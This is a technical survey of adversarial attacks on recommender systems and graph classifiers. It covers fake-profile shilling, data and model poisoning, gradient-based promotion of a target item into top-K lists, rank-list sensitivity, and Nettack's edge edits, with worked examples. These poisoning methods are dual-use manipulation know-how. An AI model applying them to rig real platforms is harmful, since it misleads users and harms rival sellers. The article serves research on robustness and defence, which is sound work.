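# Adversarial attacks on recommender systems: how items are promoted and ranked lists manipulated

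## How recommenders rank items and what an attacker can change

A recommender system selects a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as products in a shop, films on a streaming service or posts in a feed. Most of the well-known ones rely on collaborative filtering, which uses many people's past choices to predict what one person will choose. Anyone who can open an account can add to this data, so a seller may add choices that no real customer made. Research on adversarial attacks examines how far such interference can change what other people see. Much of it concerns the promotion attack, which tries to make a recommender show a chosen item (the target item) to more users.

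### From a table of purchases to a ranked list

Suppose a bookshop has four customers and five titles. P and Q are crime novels, R and S are gardening books, and T is a new cookbook that nobody has bought yet.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bought | bought | | | |
| Ben | bought | | | | |
| Chloe | | | bought | bought | |
| Dev | | bought | bought | | |

The shop has to decide which of the blanks to suggest. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives every customer and every title a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The score for a customer and a title is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The numbers have no preset meaning. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the scores fit the purchases. If each embedding has two numbers, the first might end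 up reflecting a taste for crime titles and the second a taste for gardening titles.

The blanks make the fitting awkward. As Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out, a blank may mean that Ana dislikes gardening books or only that Ana has not come across one. A model that learns to output 1 for purchases and 0 for blanks learns to output 0 for exactly the pairs it will later have to rank. Their remedy, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), trains on comparisons. For every user *u*, every item *i* that *u* has chosen and every item *j* that *u* has not, it assumes that *u* prefers *i* to *j*, and it minimises

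$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the score of item *i* for user *u*, $\Theta$ is the set of all embeddings, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when each user's chosen items outscore the unchosen ones by a wide margin, and the last term keeps the embedding values from growing without limit. The method is Bayesian because it treats $\sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj})$ as the probability that *u* prefers *i* to *j*, puts a bell-curve prior on the embeddings, and looks for the most probable embeddings given the purchases.

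The bookshop yields 22 comparisons. A real catalogue yields too many to go through, so training draws them at random and takes one small step for each. Each step adds a little of the user's embedding to the chosen item's embedding and subtracts a little of it from the unchosen item's. The step is larger when the model has the order wrong and shrinks as the chosen item's lead grows. Its weight is one half when the two items tie and about 0.05 when the chosen item already leads by 3 points. T appears in seven of the 22 comparisons, always as the unchosen item.

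Suppose training ends with the embeddings in brackets below, which are invented for the example.

| | P (1.8, 0.1) | Q (1.5, 0.4) | R (0.2, 1.8) | S (0.5, 1.4) | T (0.3, 0.3) | Top-2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2.0, 0.2) | bought | bought | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.66 | S, R |
| Ben (1.5, 0.5) | bought | 2.45 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.60 | Q, S |
| Chloe (0.3, 2.0) | 0.74 | 1.25 | bought | bought | 0.69 | Q, P |
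| Dev (1.0, 1.2) | 1.92 | bought | bought | 2.18 | 0.66 | S, P |

The shop leaves out what a customer already owns, sorts the rest by score and shows the K highest, called the top-K list. With K = 2, Ana sees S and R. The lowest score on a customer's list is that customer's cut-off score, which is 0.76 for Ana. T scores below the cut-off for all four customers.

A fake account that buys T puts the book on the winning side of comparisons for the first time, four of them if the account buys nothing else. But training on each comparison adds the fake account's embedding to T's, and an account with no other purchases has no connection to Ana's or Ben's tastes. Attackers therefore have their accounts buy other items, called filler items, and choosing these well is a separate optimisation problem.

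### Averaging over the graph

The purchase table can also be drawn as a graph, with customers and titles as nodes and purchases as edges. Graph recommenders blend each node's embedding with those of its neighbours before computing scores. He, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the simplest of these in *LightGCN*, and it is useful for seeing how the effect of a fake purchase spreads. They started from NGCF, an earlier graph recommender that had inherited trainable matrices and a nonlinear function at every layer from models built to label nodes. Those models read nodes with rich attributes, such as the words of a paper's abstract, whereas a customer in a purchase graph has only an ID. Removing both the matrices and the nonlinear function raised recall, the share of held-out choices that the top 20 recovers, from 0.1547 to 0.1742 on the Gowalla dataset. The finished model, LightGCN, beat NGCF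 by about 16% on average across three datasets, and *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced* (Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici, 2023) reproduced the original findings.

LightGCN computes a user's embedding at layer *k* + 1 from the layer-*k* embeddings of the items that the user has chosen:

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\,\sqrt{|N_i|}}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items that *u* has chosen and $N_i$ is the set of users who have chosen *i*. The same rule updates items, with the roles of users and items swapped. The rule is a weighted sum over the neighbours, though people often describe it as an average, and an item with many buyers counts for less along each edge. The model repeats the step for a few layers, usually three, and then takes a plain average over all the layers, including the starting one. It scores pairs by dot product and trains with the BPR loss. It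 learns only the starting embeddings, so it has no more parameters than matrix factorisation.

He and colleagues worked out what two such steps do. The starting embedding of user *v* enters the second-layer embedding of user *u* with the weight

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\,\sqrt{|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

Another user's influence is therefore stronger the more items the two users share, the less popular those items are, and the fewer other items that user has chosen. The same formula applies between items, with the roles of users and items swapped, and it treats fake accounts the same as real ones. Suppose a fake customer buys P and T, leaving P with three buyers, T with one, and the fake customer with two purchases. P's starting embedding then enters T's second-layer embedding with weight $\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\sqrt{3}} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or about 0.29,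 up from zero before the purchase. A fake purchase affects matrix factorisation only through the training steps it adds, but in a graph model it also changes the formula that produces T's embedding, before any further training.

### What attackers control, know and want

Fake accounts are one of several things an attacker may control. In *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) divide attacks by timing. Poisoning changes a model's training data, typically through fake users and their ratings or purchases, and the resulting bias affects many people for a long time. Evasion, which they call an adversarial attack, changes the input to an already trained model, such as the content of a product listing, without changing the model's parameters. They describe evasion as a temporary deception, which fits a tampered browsing history better than a tampered listing. An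 altered photograph or description stays up until someone removes it, and it may well be in the training data the next time the platform retrains.

Some attackers can interfere with training directly. In federated training, each user's device keeps its data, computes an update to the shared model, and sends only that update to a server, which combines the updates it receives. An attacker who controls some of the devices can upload any update, without inventing purchases to produce it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

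Attackers also vary in how much they know about the recommender. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and a black-box attacker does not. Many published attacks assume partial knowledge, such as each item's average rating or a sample of the interactions. Wang and colleagues formulate poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem trains the recommender on genuine and fake data together, and the outer problem chooses the fake data that best serve the attacker after that training. An attacker who cannot inspect the real model solves the inner problem on a surrogate model, a stand-in trained on whatever data are available, and hopes that the two behave alike. Attackers are also limited by the cost of creating each fake account and the need to look like ordinary customers.

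A demotion attack is the reverse of promotion and pushes a rival's item out of people's lists. Some attackers instead want to make recommendations so poor that users give up on the platform, which would benefit a competing platform. An attacker can also combine these aims. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a January 2005 workshop paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, considers a seller who wants one book to appear ahead of other books of its kind. The seller can't achieve this by having fake users praise the book and pan its rivals, because genuine readers of the genre like some of those rivals, and a fake user who pans them no longer resembles the readers the seller wants to reach.

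### From predicted ratings to places in a list

The first studies of such attacks dealt with star ratings and with neighbour methods, which predict your rating of an item from the ratings of the users whose past ratings correlate best with yours. Michael O'Mahony and colleagues built a formal framework for analysing how far fake profiles could shift these predictions. According to Burke and colleagues, O'Mahony's group measured robustness (how the whole system performs before and after an attack) and stability (how far the attacked item's predicted ratings shift). The group analysed an attacker with perfect knowledge, whose fake profiles match genuine ones in everything except the rating of the target. Burke and colleagues give an example on a scale from 0 to 1. The genuine user most like Alice, with a correlation of 0.97, rated a book 0.0, so the system predicts that Alice will hate it.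 An attacker adds five profiles that rate the book 1.0, one of which correlates perfectly with Alice, and the prediction changes to 1.0. Using the three nearest neighbours does not prevent this, because two of them are now fake. Real attackers are unlikely to know this much, but O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew little about the domain.

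Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested shilling, meaning fake ratings entered for gain, on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film site that their own research group ran. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each one gave top marks to 22 target films and rated every other film at random, either around the overall mean of the site or, in the better-informed version, around that film's own mean. Against a neighbour method that compares users, 100 of the better-informed fakes raised the predicted ratings of the targets by 1.3 stars. The number of target films in an average user's top 40 went from 0.57 to about 11, half the target set. Films with few ratings were the easiest to push. A method that compares films instead of users held up much better: the strongest promotion attack took the count from 0.24 to about 0.8, and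 one attack meant to demote the films made them appear more often. Across all the experiments the system's average prediction error rose by no more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched accuracy alone could easily have missed the attack. (A user who has rated 3,404 films would be easy to spot by other means, as Lam and Riedl acknowledged.)

They also questioned how earlier work had measured success. Someone who looks at ten suggestions is unaffected by a change in the predicted rating of the 500th, and in the MovieLens logs the median user had stopped browsing within the first 40 films. Measuring changes in predicted ratings could rank attacks in the opposite order from counting how often the targets reached the top 40. Against the method that compares films, 100 of the cruder fakes moved predicted ratings by only 0.069 stars but raised the targets' top-40 count by 229%. The better-informed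 ones moved ratings by 0.471 stars but raised the count by only 117%. The starting count was very small, so the percentages make both attacks look more effective than they were. *Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues, 2014), a survey of a decade of research, still described the attackers' purpose as affecting predicted ratings. A model trained by BPR does not predict star ratings, so the natural way to measure an attack on it is by changes in the list.

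The hit ratio, HR@K, does this in the simplest way. It is the share of genuine users whose top-K list contains the target item *t*:

$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{\text{number of genuine users with } t \text{ in their top-}K \text{ list}}{\text{number of genuine users}}$$

In the bookshop, HR@2 for T starts at 0. For simplicity, suppose an attack changes only T's embedding, from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.5). T now scores 1.30 with Ana, whose cut-off is 0.76, and 1.18 with Chloe, whose cut-off is 0.74, so it enters both lists. It scores 1.15 with Ben and 1.20 with Dev, whose cut-offs are 1.45 and 1.92, so it stays out of theirs. HR@2 rises to 2/4, or 0.5. T scores higher with Dev than with Chloe, but Chloe sees the book and Dev doesn't, because Dev's cut-off is much higher.

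A hit ratio measures an item's exposure, not its sales or what people come to believe about it. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards predictions that the researchers had falsified, but they note that those people may have conformed without changing their minds. The hit ratio also gives every appearance the same value, whatever else is in the list. An appearance could be worth almost nothing to a seller whose strongest rival is ranked one place above the target. Burke and colleagues proposed weighting each possible outcome by its worth to the attacker.

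## What it takes to put one item into many top-K lists

As in the bookshop, comparing the target's score with each user's cut-off shows which top-K lists the target enters after any promotion attack on a recommender that ranks items by score. The same comparison can test the common claim that attacks on rankings need coordinated changes to many items because an item's rank depends on all of its competitors.

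### One inequality for each user

Let $u$ be a user's embedding, $t$ the target's embedding, and $c_u$ the user's cut-off score, calculated with the target left out. Apart from ties, the target appears in the user's list exactly when

$$u \cdot t > c_u$$

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) uses the same condition to study which items a recommender can ever show to anyone. Each user contributes one inequality, which is linear in $t$ as long as everything else stays fixed. If embeddings have two dimensions, the target vectors that satisfy the inequality form a half-plane. An attacker who wants to reach several users needs a target vector in the overlap of their half-planes.

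Take three users, Eli, Fay and Gus, and a recommender that shows each of them two items.

| | A (3, 1) | B (1, 3) | C (2, 2) | T (0.5, 0.5) | Top-2 list | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | A, C | 2 |
| Fay (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | B, C | 2 |
| Gus (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 | B, C | 2.8 |

If T moves to (2.1, 2.1) and every other vector stays the same, T scores 2.1 with Eli, 2.1 with Fay and 2.94 with Gus, which is enough to enter all three lists. The hit ratio rises from 0 to 1, and C drops out of every list even though its own vector hasn't changed. Any vector with both numbers above 2 would have the same effect, because it would score higher than C for all three users.

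Treating the cut-offs as fixed fits an attacker who edits a product photo after training has finished. Poisoning can shift the cut-offs, because retraining on the fake data also changes how the model represents users and other items. *Talos* (2026) and *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) address a similar problem in ordinary training. Both propose ways to train a model to get the top K right, and they have to keep re-estimating each user's cut-off because it shifts throughout training.

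### From a yes-or-no hit to a margin

The hit ratio is what the attacker cares about, but it gives an optimiser nothing to work with. When T is at (0.5, 0.5), a small move in any direction leaves the hit ratio at 0, so its gradient is zero. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) therefore replaces the count with a loss that measures how far short the target falls. Written with plain scores, the loss for one user is

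$$\ell_u = \max\{\,c_u - u \cdot t,\; -\kappa\,\}$$

and the attacker minimises the sum over all genuine users who have not rated the target. (The published version compares the logarithms of the scores, so that large scores do not dominate.) If $\kappa$ is 0, a user stops counting as soon as the target enters that user's list. A positive $\kappa$ keeps the pressure on until the target leads the cut-off by that amount, which is useful when the attacker is working on a surrogate model and the real one may differ slightly.

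For a user whose top-K list does not yet include the target, the gradient of this loss with respect to $t$ is $-u$. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a small multiple of every such user's embedding to the target's. In the example, the three users' embeddings add up to (1.6, 1.8), so T first moves in that direction. With small steps and $\kappa$ at 0, it passes Fay's cut-off at about (1.83, 2.0) and Gus's soon afterwards. After that, only Eli's embedding is added, and T stops just past (2, 2.05), where it is in all three lists.

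*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) uses a smoother loss. For each item on a user's current list, it subtracts the target's score from that item's score, passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, and adds up the results. Because the target is compared with the whole list, the loss keeps falling as the target climbs past the last place. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so users for whom the target's score is far below those of the listed items have little effect on the gradient.

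A lower loss usually means more hits, but not always. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0 and T's length cannot exceed 2.5. Minimising the sum of the margins then puts T at about (1.66, 1.87), where it narrowly misses all three lists. T at (2.1, 1.3) has a larger total loss, 1.20 against 0.78, but enters Eli's list. The loss can fall when T moves closer to entering lists, even if it enters none and the seller gains nothing.

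Some recommenders have no sharp cut-off and instead pick items at random with probabilities that depend on the scores, so even a modest improvement in score increases an item's exposure. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, analyse a common rule that picks item *i* with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the item's score and a larger $\beta$ favours the top scorers more strongly. If $\beta$ is 1 and the system picks one item for Eli, moving T from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.1, 2.1) raises T's chance of being picked from 5% to 21%.

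### When one vector is enough

The "candidate attack" in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) promotes a picture in image search by changing only that picture, without coordinated changes to its competitors. The competitors still enter the calculation because, as the paper points out, a ranking model places each candidate relative to the others, whereas an image classifier labels each picture on its own. For every search in a chosen set and every competing picture, one inequality requires the edited picture to be closer to the search image than the competitor is. The attack adds up the violations and adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce the total, within a limit meant to keep the change invisible.

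If T can be any length, one vector is enough whenever some direction has a positive dot product with every user the attacker wants, because lengthening T in that direction eventually raises its scores above all of those users' cut-offs. Attackers can rarely lengthen T that freely, since the last term of the BPR loss penalises long embeddings and a limited number of fake accounts can move an embedding only so far. Many systems also rescale every embedding to length 1. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, report that nearly all leading text-retrieval models do so. In such a system an attacker can change only the direction of an item's embedding, and turning it towards some users turns it away from others.

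Limiting T's length to 2.5 changes the result of the example. T needs a first number above 2 to enter Eli's list and a second number above 2 to enter Fay's. A vector with both is more than 2.83 long, so T can enter either list but not both. T cannot enter Gus's list because Gus's embedding has length 1, so T can score at most 2.5, below the cut-off of 2.8.

If the attacker also lowers C to (1.5, 1.5), Eli's and Fay's cut-offs drop to 1.5, and T can enter both lists at (1.6, 1.6). Gus's cut-off drops only to 2.6, because A moves up into C's place. To get T into Gus's list, the attacker needs to weaken A or B too, and a small change to A is enough.

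| Items that the attacker changes | Position of T | Length of T | Lists that T enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, with no limit on length | (2.1, 2.1) | 2.97 | Eli, Fay, Gus |
| T, with length at most 2.5 | (2.1, 1.3) | 2.47 | Eli |
| T, and C to (1.5, 1.5) | (1.6, 1.6) | 2.26 | Eli, Fay |
| T, C to (1.5, 1.5), and A to (2.8, 0.9) | (1.6, 1.9) | 2.48 | Eli, Fay, Gus |

In the last two rows, coordination makes up for the limit on T, but the table doesn't show what that coordination requires. A seller can edit their own listing but not the listings for A and C. If an attacker can use only a fixed number of fake accounts, each account used to weaken C leaves one fewer to promote T. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how far each account moves each vector, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

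Even coordination can't resolve some conflicts between users. A fourth user, Hal, at (−1, 0) has Eli's scores with the sign reversed, so Hal ranks the four items in the opposite order, with T first. Moving T to (2.1, 2.1) puts it on the other three users' lists but takes it off Hal's. Moving A, B or C can't fix this, because each list holds two of the four items and Eli's top two are always Hal's bottom two. Two users with exactly opposite embeddings can't share a recommended item unless their lists cover more than half of the catalogue. Real users are seldom exact opposites, but the more their tastes diverge, the longer a single item's vector has to be to get onto all their lists.

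Targets promoted together can push each other out of a list. Once T is at (2.1, 2.1), a second target must score above 2.1 to enter Eli's list, and it then replaces T. To get both onto the list, the attacker must raise both above A, which scores 3. VENOMREC, an attack on recommenders built on language models, is also less effective with several targets than with one.

Demotion can also take several moves. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) treats it as a special case of promotion, in which the attacker raises other items until they push the unwanted one off the list. An item in place *r* of a K-item list drops out once K − *r* + 1 lower-ranked items have overtaken it. C was second on all three lists, so raising T alone was enough to remove it. Removing A from the top of Eli's list requires raising two items above it.

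The hardest goal is to put a whole group of items in a particular order. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues try to do this by editing only the picture that a shopper searches with. To put *k* items in a chosen order, the edited picture has to satisfy *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise inequalities at once, or 45 for ten items. Sometimes this is impossible. For example, if three candidates lie on a straight line, no search picture can be closest to one end, next closest to the other end and furthest from the middle. In such cases the attack satisfies as many of the inequalities as it can, and an attacker who wants the full order has to move the candidates themselves.

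### Which items and lists are possible at all

C lies exactly halfway between A and B, so every user's score for C is the average of their scores for A and B. C can tie for first place if all three scores are equal, but it can never be strictly first for any user.

Dean and colleagues prove the general rule. Some user can rank an item strictly first if and only if the item's vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the item vectors. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. A vector that is not a corner is a weighted average of other vectors, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. For a corner, there is always a direction in which it sticks out furthest, and a user who points that way ranks it first. (The formula printed in the paper allows the weights to add up to less than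 1, which would wrongly exclude T at its starting position. A user at (−1, −1) does rank it first. The rule is correct with weights that add up to exactly 1.)

Getting into a longer list is easier than coming first, as C's place on all three lists shows. It is also harder to analyse, because the number of inequalities grows roughly as the catalogue size to the power of the list length. Dean and colleagues therefore use a simpler test, checking whether an item would make the list of a hypothetical user whose embedding equals the item's own. On a MovieLens dataset of 10,681 films, about 60% passed when embeddings had 16 numbers, for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. These figures are lower bounds on the share of available films, since a film that fails the test might still appear for a different user. The films that failed tended to have fewer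 ratings and lower average ratings. If an item is unavailable to all users, no change in their tastes will put it on a list, so an attacker has to move its vector or the vectors around it.

Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, extend the rule from single items to whole lists. A user's total score for a set of items is the dot product of the user's embedding with the sum of the items' vectors, and the top-K list is the set of K items with the highest total. A set can therefore be someone's list only if its sum is a corner of the hull of all such sums. In the example, A + B is (4, 4), halfway between A + C at (5, 3) and B + C at (3, 5), so no user can have A and B as a clear top two. Lowering C to (1.5, 1.5) moves the other two sums to (4.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 4.5). This makes (4, 4) a corner, so A and B can be a clear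 top two. Gus's list changed in this way from B and C to B and A, which still did not include T.

Guo and colleagues looked at the 400 most popular films in a MovieLens model. Although 89% of the films appeared in some user's top two, only 8.1% of the 79,800 possible pairs made up any user's top two. The most similar pairs appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Users outside the dataset might see other pairs, but for most pairs of films that each appeared in some user's top two, the researchers did not find even an artificial user who would see both. Their search was heuristic, so it may have missed some. For a promotion attack, this limits which items the target can appear beside more than how many lists it can appear in. A target placed among crime novels will appear next to other crime novels, and a seller who wants it beside a particular gardening book may find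 no position that works.

As one remedy, Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several embeddings and scoring an item by the one that matches it best. If every item can rank first for some user and each user has at least K embeddings, any set of K items can form a list. A target item could then enter a user's list by matching just one of their interests, but its competitors would gain the same advantage, which would raise the score needed to enter.

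Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, count the rankings that a fixed set of item vectors can produce. For any two items, the users who prefer one and the users who prefer the other lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary through the origin. Together these boundaries cut the space of users into regions, and everyone in a region gets the same ranking. Four items in the plane, no three of them in line, have six boundaries and 12 regions, so half of the 24 conceivable orders never occur. The example has only 8, because the boundaries between A, B and C coincide. For *n* items and embeddings with *d* numbers, Ohsaka and Togashi prove that

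$$\text{number of possible top-}K\text{ rankings} \le n^{\min\{K,\,2d\}}$$

The bound matters little for short lists. There are at most $n^K$ ordered lists of K items, so the formula rules out nothing until K exceeds 2*d*. For a recommender with 64 numbers per embedding, K would have to exceed 128, far more than the ten items it might show. The bound does restrict complete rankings of a large catalogue, which is one more reason why dictating a whole order is much harder than placing one item.

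Ohsaka and Togashi also show why popular items dominate. Suppose every user ranks a group of popular items above a group of obscure ones. Then any item whose vector lies between those of the popular items also outranks the obscure ones for every user. An attacker could exploit this by moving the target item's vector in among the popular ones. The target would overtake the obscure items at once but would still have to beat the popular items that set the cut-offs.

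Does a recommender need a very large number of dimensions before it can produce every possible list? Weller and colleagues derive a minimum. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that each list must lead the remaining items by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Users with different lists must then lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many of them fit on a sphere. It follows that

$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{K}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

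For a million items, lists of ten and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 52 dimensions. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show that 2K + 1 dimensions are enough if a gap of any size will do, which is 21 for lists of ten. The widest achievable gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to K ln(*n*/K). High-dimensional models therefore have room for nearly any list in principle, and the narrow range that Guo and colleagues observed has more to do with where training puts the vectors. In their synthetic data, raising the dimension to 128 did not give existing users a wider range of pairs.

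### Small edits that reorder many lists

Bangachev and colleagues note that when listed and unlisted items have nearly equal scores, changing a few pixels in one item's image can alter which items are listed. Changing a few training records can do the same on a much larger scale, because every score depends on the trained model.

In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction and retrained the model. They tested four models that predict a user's next item from their recent history, on four datasets with 134,000 to 1.3 million interactions each. They kept the random seed and starting values the same, so the original and retrained models would have been identical without the edit. They then compared each user's two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when the rankings match and gives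 more weight to agreement near the top. Most scores were between 0.75 and 0.95, and a few fell below 0.6. In the results for one-interaction deletions, accuracy hardly changed. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the item the user chose next, changed by less than 0.001 for every model.

How drastic that is depends on the score's scale. Oh and colleagues give a score of about 0.5 for two randomly shuffled rankings, but their printed formula, at its recommended setting, would give about 0.01 for a catalogue of 1,000 items. The reported scores therefore probably weight the whole ranking far more evenly than the formula would, which makes them less informative about the part that users see.

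There are two proposed explanations for the effect. The first is that the edited record changes one training step, which changes the starting point of every later step, and the differences build up. The second is that training rewards the model only for ranking the correct next item highly, so it does not constrain how the other items are ranked. The first explanation implies that editing an early record should disrupt the rankings more than editing a late one, and in one of the models, LatentCross, it did.

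The CASPER attack links each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item, then edits the interaction with the most descendants. On a dataset of Foursquare check-ins, deleting a random interaction gave LatentCross an overlap score of 0.93, and deleting the one CASPER chose gave 0.67. The choice made little difference to an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which scored 0.78 with the random deletion and 0.77 with CASPER's.

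*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) distinguishes integrity attacks, which raise or lower chosen items, from availability attacks, which disturb the predictions as a whole. CASPER is an availability attack. It reshuffles users' lists without promoting a chosen item, so it helps a particular seller only by chance.

Lists can also change a great deal without an attacker. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), a study of models that match drug molecules to proteins, kept the data and design fixed and changed only the random seed. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but their top-10 lists shared only about two entries on average. Drug screening is very different from shopping, but the finding points to a gap in the sensitivity experiments. By fixing the seed, Oh and colleagues showed that the edit caused the change, but not that the change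 was larger than retraining with a new seed would produce. Comparing the effect with that of a new seed is also worthwhile for promotion attacks, particularly when the reported rise in hit ratio is small.

Much of the same team later tried to make lists more stable. In *FINEST* (2024), Oh, Ustun and colleagues deleted a random 0.1% of the interactions in a music dataset, about 1,300 plays, and compared the top-10 lists before and after. For the three models they tested, the Jaccard overlap (the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either) was between 0.27 and 0.32, or about four or five shared items out of ten.

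Their method takes the trained model's lists as a reference, then trains the model further on data with new random edits in every round, adding a penalty whenever the model departs from the reference order. For each list, the penalty compares every item in the top K with the next item in the list and with a competitor from the K places below the list. That makes 2K − 1 inequalities per list, whereas promoting one item takes a single inequality per user. The overlap rose to between 0.48 and 0.66, or roughly six to eight shared items, and accuracy on this dataset improved slightly.

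A recommender should not be completely stable, because it has to respond to new behaviour. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes measuring both qualities whenever a model is retrained, and its preliminary results on book ratings suggest that there may be a trade-off between them. Stability can also preserve the effects of an attack. FINEST copies its reference lists from the model it is given, so if a promotion attack has already succeeded, the method would help to keep the target where the attacker put it.

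## How attacks on graph recommenders differ from attacks on node classifiers

Graph recommenders such as LightGCN were developed from node classifiers, which assign a label to each node of a graph. A node classifier might sort the papers in a citation graph by subject or flag accounts in a payment network as fraudulent. Changing one label looks easier than getting an item onto thousands of recommendation lists. How much easier depends on what the attacker is allowed to change and how many outputs have to change together.

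### Changing one node's label

The best-known attack on a node classifier is Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) tested mainly on citation graphs in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. In these graphs, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's features record which words its abstract contains. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is trained on papers whose subjects are known and predicts the subjects of the others. It blends each paper's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a trained matrix and sets negative numbers to zero, then blends and multiplies again. This gives each paper one score per subject, and the highest-scoring subject becomes its label.

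The attacker chooses a target paper *v* and has a budget, the total number of edges and features that may change. Setting negative numbers to zero makes the effect of a change awkward to calculate, so Nettack uses a surrogate model that skips that step. The two trained matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the table of scores becomes $\hat{A}^2XW$. Here $X$ holds the papers' features. $\hat{A}$ is the table of edges, with every paper also linked to itself and each edge scaled down according to the number of links at both ends, much as in LightGCN. If $c_0$ is the right label, the attacker maximises

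$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_0}$$

The score is the log-probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the right one. The surrogate mislabels the paper once the score rises above zero.

Suppose there are only two subjects, and paper V has one neighbour, A. The words in V and A each favour the right label by 1 point, so the objective starts at −1. Another paper, B, cites paper C, and the words in each favour the wrong label by 3 points. After the attacker adds an edge between V and B, the weights in V's score are 0.39 for its own words, 0.34 for A's, 0.22 for B's and 0.14 for C's. The objective rises to 3 × (0.22 + 0.14) − 0.39 − 0.34 = 0.35, so V gets the wrong label although its text hasn't changed.

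Nettack finds such changes greedily. In each round it calculates the objective for every permitted change to an edge or a feature and makes the best one, until the budget runs out. The search is fast because only nodes within two steps of the target affect its score. The real classifier then trains on the altered graph, so this is a poisoning attack, although Zügner and colleagues also tested an evasion version.

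Nettack rules out changes that might look suspicious. The distribution of edges per node must stay nearly the same across the graph, and a paper can gain a word only if that word already appears elsewhere alongside the paper's other words. The words that Nettack changed most often in neural-network papers included "david" without the second rule, and "bayesian" and "inference" with it.

In the main experiment, the attacker's budget was the target's number of edges plus two. For each of five random splits of the data, the researchers attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate model had labelled correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and 20 chosen at random. After retraining, the share of targets that the GCN labelled correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01 on the Cora-ML citation graph, from 0.88 to 0.02 on Citeseer, and from 0.93 to 0.06 on a graph of political blogs. Adding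 random edges to nodes with other labels was much less effective, leaving 0.61 correct on Cora-ML. When the attacker could manipulate five of the target's neighbours but not the target itself, 0.67 of the targets kept their labels.

The attack budget was generous. The average paper in Cora-ML has between five and six edges, so the attacker could make about eight changes, enough to give the paper more new neighbours than it had originally.

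### How well node classifiers hold up now

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran Nettack and six other attacks in about 453,000 experiments. With a single edge change, Nettack flipped 30% of a GCN's targets on Cora, or 33% when the model was retrained on the altered graph. With five changes, misclassification reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer.

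The choice of targets also affects the results. Ngo and colleagues included the nodes with the most and the fewest edges, and found that even undefended models mislabelled the best-connected ones only 5% to 28% of the time. Zügner and colleagues had found such nodes only slightly harder to attack, but they allowed the attacker more changes when a node had more edges. When the benchmark's attacks changed features instead of edges, they succeeded on 95% of poorly connected nodes and 12% of well-connected ones. Lam and Riedl likewise found that films with few ratings were the easiest to push.

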